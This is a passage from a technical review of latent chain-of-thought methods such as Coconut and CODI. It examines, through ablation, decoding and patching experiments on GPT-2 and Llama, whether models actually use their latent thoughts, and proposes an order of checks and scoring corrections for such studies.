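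The evidence that width matters comes from a separate experiment that fixed the depth at two layers. Accuracy rose from 64.9% at a width of 64 to 75.4% at 256, 91.6% at 384 and 96.7% at 768. Adding layers didn't make up for a narrow vector. At widths of 64 or less, even models with twelve layers reached at most 68.3%. The search that Zhu and colleagues built by hand uses three blocks of coordinates, each with one direction per symbol, plus some coordinates for position. With 40 symbols, that comes to a little over 120 coordinates. These fit easily in a model of width 256, so the extra width probably makes it easier to find a solution during training.

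Rizvi-Martel and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions about whether deeper models need their latent thoughts. In the main text, they report that deeper models still need them, based on single runs in which the twelve-layer model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 34.1% without latent thoughts. In the appendix, they conclude from the three-seed results that deeper models can often get the answer without them. The probabilities at each step support the appendix's conclusion, because in the eight- and twelve-layer models the target appears early and there is no progression along the route. But the twelve-layer model's accuracy without latent thoughts varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 23 points) that a single trained model could have supported either conclusion.

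### Stopping the reasoning early

Removing every latent thought shows whether the model needs any of them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested how many it needs by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after zero to five thoughts and comparing each answer with the one the model gave after all six.

Suppose a model's answers to Carmen's puzzle problem, after zero to six thoughts, are 30, 40, 70, 90, 70, 70 and 70. The first match comes after two thoughts, when the model first gives its final answer, 70. The stable match comes after four, because the answer never changes from then on. Both are measured against the model's own final answer, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer also gets a low score.

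Comparing the first match with the stable match guards against lucky matches. If a model's answers to a two-option question were coin flips until the sixth thought, its first match would come after one thought on average, but its stable match would come after about five.

On ProsQA, Coconut models reached both matches with essentially zero thoughts. CODI reached its stable match after 4% of its thoughts with GPT-2 and 0.7% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On PrOntoQA, every latent model needed less than 1% of its thoughts. Models that wrote out their steps needed 75% to 98% of them on ProsQA and about half on PrOntoQA.

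The results were different for arithmetic, tested on GSM8k-Aug. With GPT-2, the stable match came after 69% of Coconut's six latent thoughts (about four) and 54% of CODI's six (about three). With Llama, it came after 23% and 38%, respectively. These models use some of their latent thoughts, but they often settle on an answer well before the last thought.

Early stopping also creates an unfamiliar state, particularly for CODI, which always has six latent thoughts in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore kept all six positions but replaced each latent thought with the average one at that position, which contains nothing specific to the question. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. On GSM8k-Aug, accuracy with GPT-2 fell by 26.0 points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 5.8 points for Coconut and 25.0 for CODI.

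When average vectors replace their latent thoughts, the Llama versions of Coconut and CODI score about 30% and 31%. That is about as well as a Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer directly, without latent thoughts, which scored 30.1%. The GPT-2 versions fall to roughly 7% and 11%, well below the 16.8% of a GPT-2 model trained to answer directly. They may have learned less about answering directly, or the average vectors may have disrupted them.

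### One model that answers in three ways

A latent model could outperform a direct one by a wide margin because of its training, even if its latent thoughts don't help when it runs. The latent model learned from written solutions that the direct model never saw. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, Coconut on GPT-2 also trained for 50 epochs, while the direct model trained for only 25.

To remove these differences, they followed a method that Cywiński and colleagues introduced in 2025 and trained single networks that can answer directly, write out their steps or use latent thoughts. The training loss adds the three modes with equal weight:

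loss = loss with latent thoughts + loss with written steps + loss with a direct answer,

plus the matching loss in the case of CODI. Special markers select the mode. For a direct answer, the end-of-reasoning marker comes immediately after the question. In latent mode, a start marker and six latent thoughts come first. Answering without latent thoughts is then something the network has practised.

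The table compares these networks with the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained for one mode only.

| Task | Method and base model | Separate direct model | Separate latent model | Three-mode: direct | Three-mode: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | Coconut, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 98.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| ProsQA | CODI, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| ProsQA | Coconut, Llama | 87.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
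| ProsQA | CODI, Llama | 87.8% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, GPT-2 | 16.8% | 33.1% | 22.4% | 22.1% |
| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, GPT-2 | 16.8% | 42.2% | 27.8% | 33.7% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Coconut, Llama | 30.1% | 35.7% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| GSM8k-Aug | CODI, Llama | 30.1% | 56.0% | 36.1% | 33.7% |

On ProsQA, the Coconut GPT-2 network scored 94.2% in direct mode, 18 points above a GPT-2 trained only to answer directly. Since it scored no higher in latent mode, Coconut's advantage on this task comes from its training, and the trained model keeps that advantage without producing any latent thoughts.

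On GSM8k-Aug, the direct mode also came within 2.4 points of the latent mode in three of the four networks. In the fourth, CODI on GPT-2, latent thoughts added 5.9 points. The small gaps in the other three seem to contradict the early-stopping results, in which arithmetic models clearly needed their latent thoughts.

The two findings are compatible because a network can need its latent thoughts in latent mode without performing better in that mode than in direct mode. In latent mode, it may rely on its latent thoughts for the subtotals and fail when they are missing, even though the same network would have reached the right answer by another method in direct mode.

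On arithmetic, learning three modes at once made the latent mode worse. In every GSM8k-Aug row, it is between 6 and 22 points less accurate than the separate latent model. With CODI on Llama, it scored 33.7%, compared with 56.0% for the separate model, and no direct mode in the table comes near 56%. Cywiński and colleagues got 41.6% with latent thoughts and 36.7% without them from a similar network, so the results also depend on the training run. The three-mode comparison is conclusive for ProsQA, but on arithmetic it may be comparing direct answers with a weakened form of latent reasoning.

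### Stronger supervision of the latent thoughts

If the usual training lets models bypass their latent thoughts, training the thoughts more directly might prevent this. Cui and colleagues compared two weakly supervised methods, Coconut and CODI, with two strongly supervised ones, SIM-CoT (here CODI plus the reconstruction loss) and CoLaR. CoLaR averages the vectors of every few consecutive tokens (five in these experiments) in the written solution and trains the latent thoughts to match the averages.

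When Cui and colleagues set the number of latent thoughts to zero, CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8k and to about 50% on ProsQA. The accuracy of the other three methods hardly changed on ProsQA. On GSM8k, CODI with Llama still scored around 30%, close to the scores for the direct model and the averaged thoughts in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments.

They then left the latent thoughts in place and added random noise before the model answered. For the models that write their steps, they added the noise to the last token before the answer. The table gives accuracy before and after.

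| Method | GSM8k, GPT-2 | GSM8k, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | ProsQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut (weak) | 34.1% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 20.6% | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI (weak) | 43.6% → 8.9% | 55.6% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT (strong) | 42.2% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 10.1% | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR (strong) | 18.4% → 2.8% | 25.2% → 3.3% | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
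| Written steps | 43.6% → 0.1% | 61.7% → 0.0% | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that strong supervision reduces shortcuts. The cleanest comparison is between CODI and SIM-CoT, which differ mainly in the reconstruction loss. With Llama on GSM8k, CODI scored 27.5% under the noise and SIM-CoT scored 10.1%, which fits their conclusion. But with GPT-2 the difference is under two points, and with Llama on ProsQA, SIM-CoT still scored 97.6%. Most of the remaining evidence comes from CoLaR, which differs from the others in more than its supervision and is much less accurate at arithmetic. Strong supervision may help, but SIM-CoT's supervision didn't make Llama need its latent thoughts on ProsQA.

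### What very large noise can show

The noise had a standard deviation of 100 in each coordinate. A GPT-2 vector has 768 coordinates, so the length of the noise vector is about

100 · √768 ≈ 2,770,

and the average latent thought has a length of 24. In Llama, with 2,048 coordinates, the figures are about 4,530 and 44. The original vector makes up less than 1% of the length of the result. Since these networks rescale a vector before each attention and feed-forward step, the noise doesn't make the numbers explode, but what those steps receive is practically a random direction.

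The test therefore amounts to replacing a latent thought with a random vector. If the answer stays right, the model didn't need the content of that thought. This is good evidence for most of the ProsQA results. However, Cui and colleagues don't make clear whether they disturbed every latent thought or only the last one. If they disturbed only the last, earlier thoughts could still have supplied the answer. They also report two different figures for Coconut on GPT-2 after noise, 89.0% in one table and 97.8% in another.

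A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. On ProsQA, the models that write their steps dropped to 0.4% or less, so the noise must have disrupted their ability to produce an answer at all. The contrast between written and latent reasoning in the last row is therefore weak evidence that written steps matter more. Noise no longer than the latent thought would do less general damage, and increasing it gradually would show how sensitive the answer is.

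### Making GPT-2 depend on its latent thoughts

Cui and colleagues also changed Coconut's training, which mattered more than the choice between their four methods. They had noticed that a fully trained Coconut model, when given fewer latent thoughts than usual, often answered immediately instead of writing out the remaining steps. The early stages had trained it to write those steps, but the later stages seemed to have undone this.

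One change was to keep using data from earlier stages. At stage k, they drew examples from each stage i up to k in proportion to i + 1. This raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k-Aug from 34.1% to 41.1%. The other change, for ProsQA, was to make the model predict only the next step in the early stages, so that it wouldn't learn to go straight from question to answer.

GPT-2's accuracy on ProsQA with noise was 97.8% under the original recipe, 94.8% with only the first change, and 93.8% with only the second. With both changes, accuracy was 93.6% without noise and 4.4% with it.

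This fine-tuned GPT-2 was pretrained and still fails without intact latent thoughts, so pretraining doesn't rule out such dependence. The two changes also closely resemble the recipe for the models trained from scratch, which mixes in data from earlier stages and trains the model to name only the next node. The difference Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found between fine-tuned and from-scratch models may therefore have more to do with what the model is trained to predict at each stage than with pretraining. Training a small model from scratch with the original Coconut stages would test this.

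A score of 4.4% identifies a GPT-2 model whose latent thoughts would be worth decoding, but like the 13.8%, it doesn't measure how much information those thoughts carry.

### Whether supervision narrows the options

Cui and colleagues argue that strong supervision leaves a latent thought less room to hold several candidates. To measure this, they let each model complete its latent thoughts on a GSM8k problem, sampled 100 answers and counted the distinct ones. With GPT-2, the average count was 15.8 for Coconut trained with the reused data, 13.6 for SIM-CoT, 13.0 for CODI and 3.2 for CoLaR.

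The first and last of these figures fit the proposed trade-off. But SIM-CoT, which has stronger supervision than CODI, produced a slightly higher number of distinct answers both here and with Llama, where it averaged 7.5 to CODI's 6.4. CoLaR's average with Llama, 7.6, was also higher than CODI's. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts reduce its diversity. This explanation is possible, but it makes the trade-off harder to test.

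Uncertainty alone can also produce many distinct answers. A model unsure of one multiplication may give a dozen different totals while considering only one way to solve the problem.

In another experiment, they looked more directly at the intermediate steps by letting the retrained Coconut model take some steps as latent thoughts and write the rest, sampling 100 continuations. After one latent step, these contained 18.8 different next steps on average, compared with 3.7 after one written step. At least one continuation reached the right answer on 82% of problems, compared with 62% for written reasoning. But latent thoughts didn't make the model better at picking the right answer. Its most common answer was right on about 44% of problems after one step of either kind. After five steps, it was right on 39% with latent thoughts and 44% with written steps.

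### An order for the checks

The cheaper checks should come first, since a negative result can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Train the same network to answer directly, on the same puzzles and for as many epochs. Its accuracy is the baseline for every later test. On two-option questions, report the 50% from guessing as well.
2. Train the latent model with at least three random seeds, and record what each stage predicts and whether data from earlier stages return. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' deeper models show how far single runs can mislead.
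3. Remove all latent thoughts and compare the probabilities of the possible answers, so that a badly formatted reply doesn't count as lost information. Count the puzzles that change in each direction, because the average can stay the same while individual answers change. If almost nothing changes, move to a harder task or examine the vectors at the question's positions instead.
4. If accuracy falls, keep the positions and fill them with average latent thoughts. A fall to the level of the direct model suggests that the thoughts carried useful information. A fall far below it suggests that the replacement also disrupted the model.
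5. Stop the reasoning after each number of thoughts and find the stable match. Thoughts that come after it may contain readable values, but the answer no longer depends on having them.
6. Train a three-mode network to find out whether latent thoughts improve on direct answers after the same training. First check that its latent mode is about as accurate as the separate latent model, since otherwise the comparison will favour direct answers.

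## Decoding intermediate steps and comparing with control models

A model can depend on its latent thoughts even when they don't contain the correct intermediate steps, so researchers have to decode the thoughts to find out what they contain. The two best-known decoding results come from the papers that introduced Coconut and CODI, neither of which decoded a comparison model. Later researchers did, and they found much the same patterns in models that don't reason in the way the patterns were taken to show.

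### A search through the graph

Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker after k latent thoughts, so that the model had to write the remaining steps, and recording the probability of each category it could name next. In their worked example, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, rorpus, a child of grimpus, had the highest, 0.87. A solver that always committed to the most probable step would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues concluded that the first thought had kept several branches open, as in a breadth-first search.

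They then checked the whole ProsQA test set by adding up the probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates. After the first thought, the second and third candidates added a lot to the total. After the second thought they added less, so the model had narrowed its options. Near the ends of the graph, nodes that led to the target got high probabilities and nodes that didn't got low ones. The difference was less clear for nodes further from the ends.

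However, these are probabilities for the next written step, which the model learned to predict during Coconut's training stages. Moderate values for four categories are consistent with a latent thought that represents four branches, but also with a model that can't predict which category comes next.

### Numbers in the latent thoughts

Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's six latent thoughts with the logit lens and kept the top five words for each. In one arithmetic problem, the thoughts decoded to 20, 7 and 27, with meaningless words in between. The numbers used to compute each result were often among the ten positions the thought attended to most.

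They also compared the decoded words with the reference solutions. The intermediate results matched in 97.1% of problems with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. These figures cover only problems that CODI answered correctly. Also, five words from each of six thoughts provide as many as 30 chances to match a number.

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the intermediate results, and it scored 34.0% on GSM8k. Training it to write the operators as well raised this to 35.7%, still well below CODI's 43.7%. They infer that CODI learns more than the numbers decoded with the lens, since otherwise a model trained to write those numbers should do equally well. However, the two kinds of training differ in other ways too, which could explain some of the gap.

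In 2025, the researchers who introduced the three-mode network from the previous section ran a more controlled test. They trained a CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, on arithmetic and common-sense questions. They then made 1,000 test problems by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 · 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

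The logit lens showed 8 in the third latent vector and 16 in the fifth. Across all 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer did not appear, which fits CODI's training on teacher text that leaves out the last equation.

The team then tested whether the model used these values by replacing one latent vector at a time with an average over other problems. Accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but when the values differed, replacing the third or fifth vector noticeably lowered accuracy. Both kinds of replacement would have preserved a general signal such as "multiply next", so these two vectors must carry information specific to the values.

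In another test, the team put a different second value into the fifth vector and worked out what the answer should become. For example, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than after a random replacement, although the rate was not very high. The question still contained the original numbers, from which the model could partly work out the original answer.

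To remove this second source, the team averaged the question's internal vectors over 50 versions of each template, which blurred the specific numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back its original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact problems. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well, while vectors with different values did not restore any accuracy.

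This is good evidence that the model uses the numbers the lens finds. But every template needs exactly two intermediate values, and the numbers are small. The gap between 20% and 55% also shows that the model normally relies on the question as well as its latent thoughts.

### Storing and computing in turn

*Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) proposes that CODI's even-numbered steps store numbers and its odd-numbered steps perform the operations. Its evidence comes from attention patterns, patching and sparse autoencoders (networks that break a vector down into many possible features, only a few of which are active at once). Shen and colleagues had already suggested that the meaningless words between results might mark calculations that need more than one pass.

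The values in the Llama model's third and fifth vectors seem to contradict this, since both numbers are odd. But the two studies probably number the vectors differently. The Llama results make sense only if the vector produced at the start marker counts as the first of seven. Random replacements for the last two vectors did no harm, and if there were only six vectors, those two would include the fifth, which does matter. If the vector at the start marker is instead numbered zero, the two values are in vectors 2 and 4, and the studies agree.

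The evidence for storage is better than the evidence for computation. If a number can be read from an even vector and replacing it changes the answer, the vector stores that value. At odd positions the lens mostly finds nothing. The model may be calculating there, or only producing something like punctuation. The Llama team replaced those vectors with ones from problems with different numbers, and accuracy did not drop, so any calculation there must take its numbers from other positions through attention.

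Another researcher later examined the same Llama model with a tuned lens, which applies a small trained translation at each layer before decoding it into words. Correct numbers appeared most often at thoughts 2 and 4, whether the researcher counted only the top word or the top ten. At thoughts 3 and 5, the probabilities were spread over more words. The researcher took this as a sign of computation, but it shows only that the lens gave no clear reading there. A linear probe for distinguishing final answers from intermediate values also responded most strongly at thoughts 3 and 5, but its data contained about four intermediate values for every final answer.

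The follow-up also reports that the tuned lens finds the final answer in odd-numbered thoughts, where the ordinary lens misses it. Its example is the recruiting team problem, for which it treats 10 as the answer, but the correct answer is 24. The 10 could be the model's own wrong answer or the product 5 · 2, so this example doesn't show that the thoughts contain the solution.

The lens's output also depended on which thoughts it was trained on. A version trained only on odd thoughts produced numbers at almost every position, including the one before latent reasoning began, so at least some of those numbers came from the lens itself.

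### The same patterns without recurrence

Aswal and colleagues applied both kinds of decoding to Coconut, CODI and four comparison models. One of these, pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's training stages, but each thought position receives a fixed learned vector instead of the previous hidden vector. These positions can still attend to the question and to one another, but the model lacks the recurrence, the step in which the output of one pass becomes the input to the next.

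Hao and colleagues had trained such a model but did not decode it. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, close to Coconut's 97.0%, but was ten percentage points less accurate than Coconut on GSM8k.

The second comparison model keeps Coconut's recurrence but changes its curriculum. Each training step has a 30% chance of using an example from a stage other than the scheduled one. The other two comparison models are a model trained on written steps and the original pretrained model with no training on the task. Aswal and colleagues made both produce latent thoughts for the decoding tests.

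For ProsQA, they supplied the word "Every" after k thoughts and compared the probabilities of all the nodes k links from the start. The table shows how often the most probable node leads to the target.

| GPT-2 model | After 1 thought | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No task training | 68.8% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 57.7% |
| Written steps | 83.9% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 70.3% |
| Pause-as-thought | 64.9% | 71.6% | 88.6% | 97.3% |
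| Coconut | 65.1% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
| Coconut, changed curriculum | 90.7% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 70.9% |
| CODI | 64.4% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |

Pause-as-thought matches Coconut's rise without any recurrence, and its probabilities narrow in the same way. On a scale where 1 means an even spread over the candidates, its spread falls from 0.51 to 0.13 between the first and fourth thoughts, while Coconut's falls from 0.47 to 0.14. The changed curriculum keeps the recurrence but reverses the trend. In Llama, pause-as-thought again reproduces Coconut's pattern, but the changed curriculum does not reverse it, and the model's confidence peaks partway through instead.

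The method of measurement may explain much of the rise. In ProsQA, the target is always at least three links from the start, so it cannot be among the scored nodes until the third thought. The scores of Coconut, pause-as-thought and CODI all jump at that thought. A model that chose the target while processing the question, as fine-tuned models often do, could produce this jump without searching during its latent thoughts. Leaving out puzzles whose target is at the scored depth would test this explanation.

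The changed curriculum's high starting point may also have little to do with search. After one thought, the model trained on it gave the candidate nodes 97% of the probability, while the original Coconut gave them almost none, so Coconut's measured spread at that point describes how it divides a tiny amount of probability. The changed curriculum keeps training the model to write early steps, whereas Cui and colleagues found that a fully trained Coconut model often skips straight to the answer. The test may be picking up this difference in what the models tend to write.

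GPT-2 with no task training ranked a correct first step highest in 81.3% of puzzles before any latent thoughts, compared with 63.8% for Coconut. Cheng and Zhang found that correct first steps have extra outgoing links, which probably contribute to GPT-2's high score. Each link puts the name after the word "Every" in one more statement, and a language model prompted to continue from "Every" tends to repeat a frequent name.

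### More readable, less accurate

For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues counted a hit when the words decoded from a thought included any intermediate value from the reference solution. They read seven positions, numbered 0 to 6. The table gives the hit rate over all seven and each model's accuracy on the problems.

| Model | GPT-2: hits | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: hits | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
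| No task training | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written steps | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Pause-as-thought | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut, changed curriculum | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

Readable thoughts don't guarantee accurate arithmetic. With GPT-2, pause-as-thought has the most hits but the lowest accuracy of the trained models. With Llama, the changed curriculum has the fewest hits but the second-highest accuracy.

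But the overall hit rate understates how readable CODI's best positions are, because it averages positions that hold numbers with positions that don't. In the GPT-2 version, the hit rates are between 70% and 75% at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, and 0.5% or less at positions 1, 3 and 5. The control, Pause-as-thought, scores between 59% and 66% at every position. CODI's best positions are therefore easier to read than any of the control's, though the control is readable at more positions.

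The alternation also appears in other GPT-2 models. The model trained on written steps never learned to use latent thoughts, yet its hit rates are between 36% and 52% at even positions and between 7% and 12% at odd ones. Coconut alternates too, but its numbers are at the odd positions. The pattern may come partly from learning written equations, in which numbers alternate with symbols.

In Aswal and colleagues' Llama version of CODI, the strict alternation disappears. The hit rate is 71.8% at position 0, 44.3% at position 3, 53.3% at position 6, and below 20% everywhere else. At positions 2 and 4, where the earlier Llama study found its two values, the rates are 0.8% and 19.5%. Both groups trained CODI on the same base model, so the location of a stored number can change with the training run or the type of problem.

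### What the controls rule out

The search pattern and readable subtotals both appear in Pause-as-thought, which has no recurrence, so neither is evidence that a model reasons by feeding its thoughts back to itself. Alternation also appears in the written-steps model, which was trained without CODI's method, so it isn't evidence of that method.

These results don't rule out that the models use the decoded values. Pause-as-thought can compute a subtotal at one position over its twelve layers, and later positions can read it through attention, so its decoded values could be as useful to it as CODI's are. The replacement experiments on the earlier Llama model are better evidence of whether a model uses these values, because they tested how changing the values affected the answers. Aswal and colleagues also ran interventions and found that how strongly latent thoughts influence the output depends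 on the model and task.

Pause-as-thought also differs from CODI in both recurrence and training, since it follows Coconut's curriculum. A matched control for CODI would keep its training losses and replace only the recurrent vectors with fixed ones. The fairer comparison in the table is between pause-as-thought and Coconut, but its results are inconsistent. Coconut has fewer hits than pause-as-thought in GPT-2 (45.4% against 62.1%) and more in Llama (72.5% against 58.2%).

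### Scoring a decoded step

A hit rate means little until we know how often the same procedure would succeed by luck. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a problem has two intermediate values between 1 and 50, and a useless decoder lists five different random numbers from that range at each of six thoughts. The chance that one list misses both values is

(45 · 44)/(50 · 49) ≈ 0.81,

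so 19% of the lists score a hit. The chance of at least one hit somewhere in the six lists is

1 − 0.81⁶ ≈ 72%.

If the decoder gave only one number per thought, these figures would fall to 4% and 22%. One way to correct for chance is to divide the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. A real decoder that found a value somewhere in 80% of problems, using five words per thought, would score (80 − 72)/(100 − 72), or 29%. A decoder whose single top word was right at 60% of thoughts would score (60 − 4)/(100 − 4), or 58%, which is a better result despite the lower raw figure.

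Small and round numbers are common both in school problems and in decoded lists, so a decoded number can match an intermediate step by chance. To account for this, the researcher shuffles the labels, scoring the words decoded from each problem against the steps of another problem with the same number of steps, and uses that hit rate as the chance level. A linear probe needs retraining on the shuffled labels before the comparison.

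Shuffling won't detect a model that combines numbers from the question at random. For the problem about the recruiting team, a researcher could count how often the lens shows 6, 7, 10 or 15, which are sums or products of 2, 3 and 5 but not steps in the solution. If these decoys appear as often as 8 and 16, finding 8 and 16 isn't evidence that the model did the right calculation. Values that appear in the question need to be counted separately.

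It is also necessary to compare with the base model, which can score as high as the trained model overall. The base model's score is close to zero with GPT-2, but Llama without task training has 30.7% hits, about the same as CODI's 30.2%. Comparing the models position by position is more accurate and shows a large difference at position 0, where CODI reaches 71.8% and the base model only 34.0%.

Step order needs its own score, but matching thoughts to steps by position can mislead. Aswal and colleagues checked whether the first thought matched the first step, the second thought the second step, and so on. For CODI with GPT-2, the match was 63.9% at the first position, 15.3% at the third and 3.2% at the fifth. They take the decline, which appears in every model, as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. But the rates appear to be shares of all 1,319 test problems, most of which have fewer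 than five steps. The score also counts regular gaps as errors, so a model that stored its first three results in order at the first, third and fifth positions would match only once.

A better score would depend on whether the values appear in an order the solution allows, not on their exact positions. When a problem has several valid solutions, the score would also have to count any of them as correct. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attempt this by searching the decoded words for complete solution traces.

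## Changing latent thoughts to test what they do

Pause-as-thought, the comparison model without recurrence, stored many readable subtotals but was still worse at arithmetic than models with less readable thoughts. To find out whether a model uses the subtotals it stores, researchers have to change the latent thoughts and check whether the answer changes.

### How much a patch restores

Aswal and colleagues ran each model three times. The clean run uses the original question, and the corrupted run uses another question from the same data set with a different answer. In the patched run, the model reads the second question again, but the researchers overwrite the vector at a chosen position and layer with the one from the clean run. They then compare the probabilities that the three runs give to the words of the answer. Their measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities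 are identical and grows as they move apart:

recovery = 1 − KL(clean, patched) / KL(clean, corrupted).

Suppose the corrupted run is 2.0 away from the clean run and the patch reduces this distance to 0.5. The recovery score is then 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. A patch that reduces the distance to 0 scores 1, one that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and one that increases it to 3.0 scores −0.5.

A high score doesn't always mean that patching restored the original answer. If the clean run gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the corrupted run gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the patched run gives 0.45 and 0.55, the score is 0.74, but the patched model would still choose the wrong answer.

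On ProsQA, copying the question's vectors restored most of the clean output in every GPT-2 model, but copying the latent thoughts restored none of it. On arithmetic, copying a single thought restored little in Coconut and CODI, but copying all the thoughts together restored more than any other patch, even though the input was still the wrong question.

This test makes the question and the latent thoughts disagree, so it measures which one the model follows. A score of zero on ProsQA doesn't prove that the thoughts contain no information, because the two questions usually offer different categories. A thought that recorded only "the first option" couldn't supply the name "lempus". When Aswal and colleagues patched the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers separately, the ProsQA thoughts did have a small effect.

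### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues also removed all the latent thoughts. The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | Graphs, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Graphs, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Coconut, changed curriculum | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
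| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 99.8% → 99.8% | 44.6% → 23.5% |

The changed curriculum is the exception, since GPT-2 trained with it became better at arithmetic without its latent thoughts. It probably wrote its steps out instead, because this curriculum keeps returning to earlier training stages, including the one in which the model writes the full solution. The scores without thoughts, 39.1% and 49.4%, are close to those of the models trained on written steps, 41.9% and 53.3%, so removing the latent thoughts probably doesn't remove this model's reasoning.

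With Llama, removing Coconut's thoughts lowers its arithmetic score by 21 points, but patching in all the thoughts from the clean run restores almost nothing. The model may need those positions filled, but not with anything specific to the problem. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe filled them with average thoughts, their Llama version of Coconut lost only 5.8 points, which supports this interpretation. Much of the 21-point loss could therefore come from putting the model in a state that didn't occur in training.

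Unchanged accuracy is also ambiguous, because backup circuits may take over when the latent thoughts are removed. Aswal and colleagues therefore propose treating the thoughts' influence as a matter of degree, and object to the labels "used" and "bypassed" that Cui and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues apply.

### The directions that affect the answer

To measure small influences, Aswal and colleagues looked for the directions in which changing a latent thought most affects the answer. For each thought in each problem, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase the loss fastest. They then found the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of these gradients. For Coconut on GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the set contained about 12 directions on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic.

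The intervention splits each thought h into the part that lies along these directions, h_B, and the rest:

new h = (h − h_B) + α · h_B.

Setting α to 0 deletes the sensitive part, and the largest setting, 100, makes it 100 times larger. As a control, the researchers scaled an equal number of random directions in the same way.

Deleting the sensitive part lowered every model's accuracy on arithmetic, but deleting the random part did not. For Coconut, the size of the deletion can't explain this difference, because the sensitive part has 37% of the length of a GPT-2 thought, and 127 random directions would contain about √(127/768), or 41%. This is good evidence that the model's arithmetic depends on particular content in the vector. Large amplification is less informative, because it changed about as many answers along random directions as along sensitive ones.

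On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part left accuracy intact. But strongly amplifying it changed Coconut's and pause-as-thought's answers significantly more often than amplifying the part along random directions, even though the random intervention again changed the thoughts more. Coconut's sensitive part is only 2.6% of a thought's length, so at α = 100 the intervention adds a vector about 2.6 times as long as the thought. The part along twelve random directions is about 12.5% of the thought's length, so the control adds a vector about 12 times as long as the thought.

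Aswal and colleagues conclude that even the ProsQA thoughts keep a graded influence on the answer. But the amplified vectors are unlike anything the network normally receives, so the result shows that the later computation can respond to these directions, not that it does so when the thought has its usual strength. At that strength, removal and patching had almost no effect on this task. Aswal and colleagues accept that such interventions can push a model into unnatural states, and they suggest that this is why pause-as-thought on Llama showed no effect until a sudden jump at α = 100.

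Finding the sensitive directions also doesn't show what they represent. An experimenter who knows that 127 directions matter for arithmetic doesn't know which of them, if any, stores a subtotal. The method failed for GPT-2 trained with the changed curriculum, where removing the thoughts lowered ProsQA accuracy by 4.2 points but no small set of directions accounted for the loss.

### Changing one link and moving the thought

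Cheng and Zhang recovered much of the algorithm that a small latent model uses. Their best evidence comes from the bottleneck model, which answers using only its six latent thoughts. Its training puzzles had 3 to 6 links, and its hardest test puzzles had 7 to 12.

The main experiment can be illustrated with two chains, r→b→d→t and u→w→x→v. The question is whether r is a t or a v, and the answer is t. The experimenter makes a second puzzle by swapping the ends of the two links at depth two, so that b→d becomes b→x and w→x becomes w→d. Now r leads to b, x and v, and the answer is v. The names, the order of the statements and the number of links at each node stay the same, which rules out the degree cues found in earlier puzzles.

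The experimenter runs the model on both puzzles, copies one latent thought from the second run into the first, lets the model compute the remaining thoughts from there, and checks the answer. Suppose the model moves one link per thought. After one link, both runs have reached b, so copying that thought changes nothing. After two links, the second run has reached x. Both puzzles contain the link from x to v, so copying that thought should change the first run's answer from t to v. If the puzzles differed at a later link instead, the answer should change only when the copied thought comes from later in the run.

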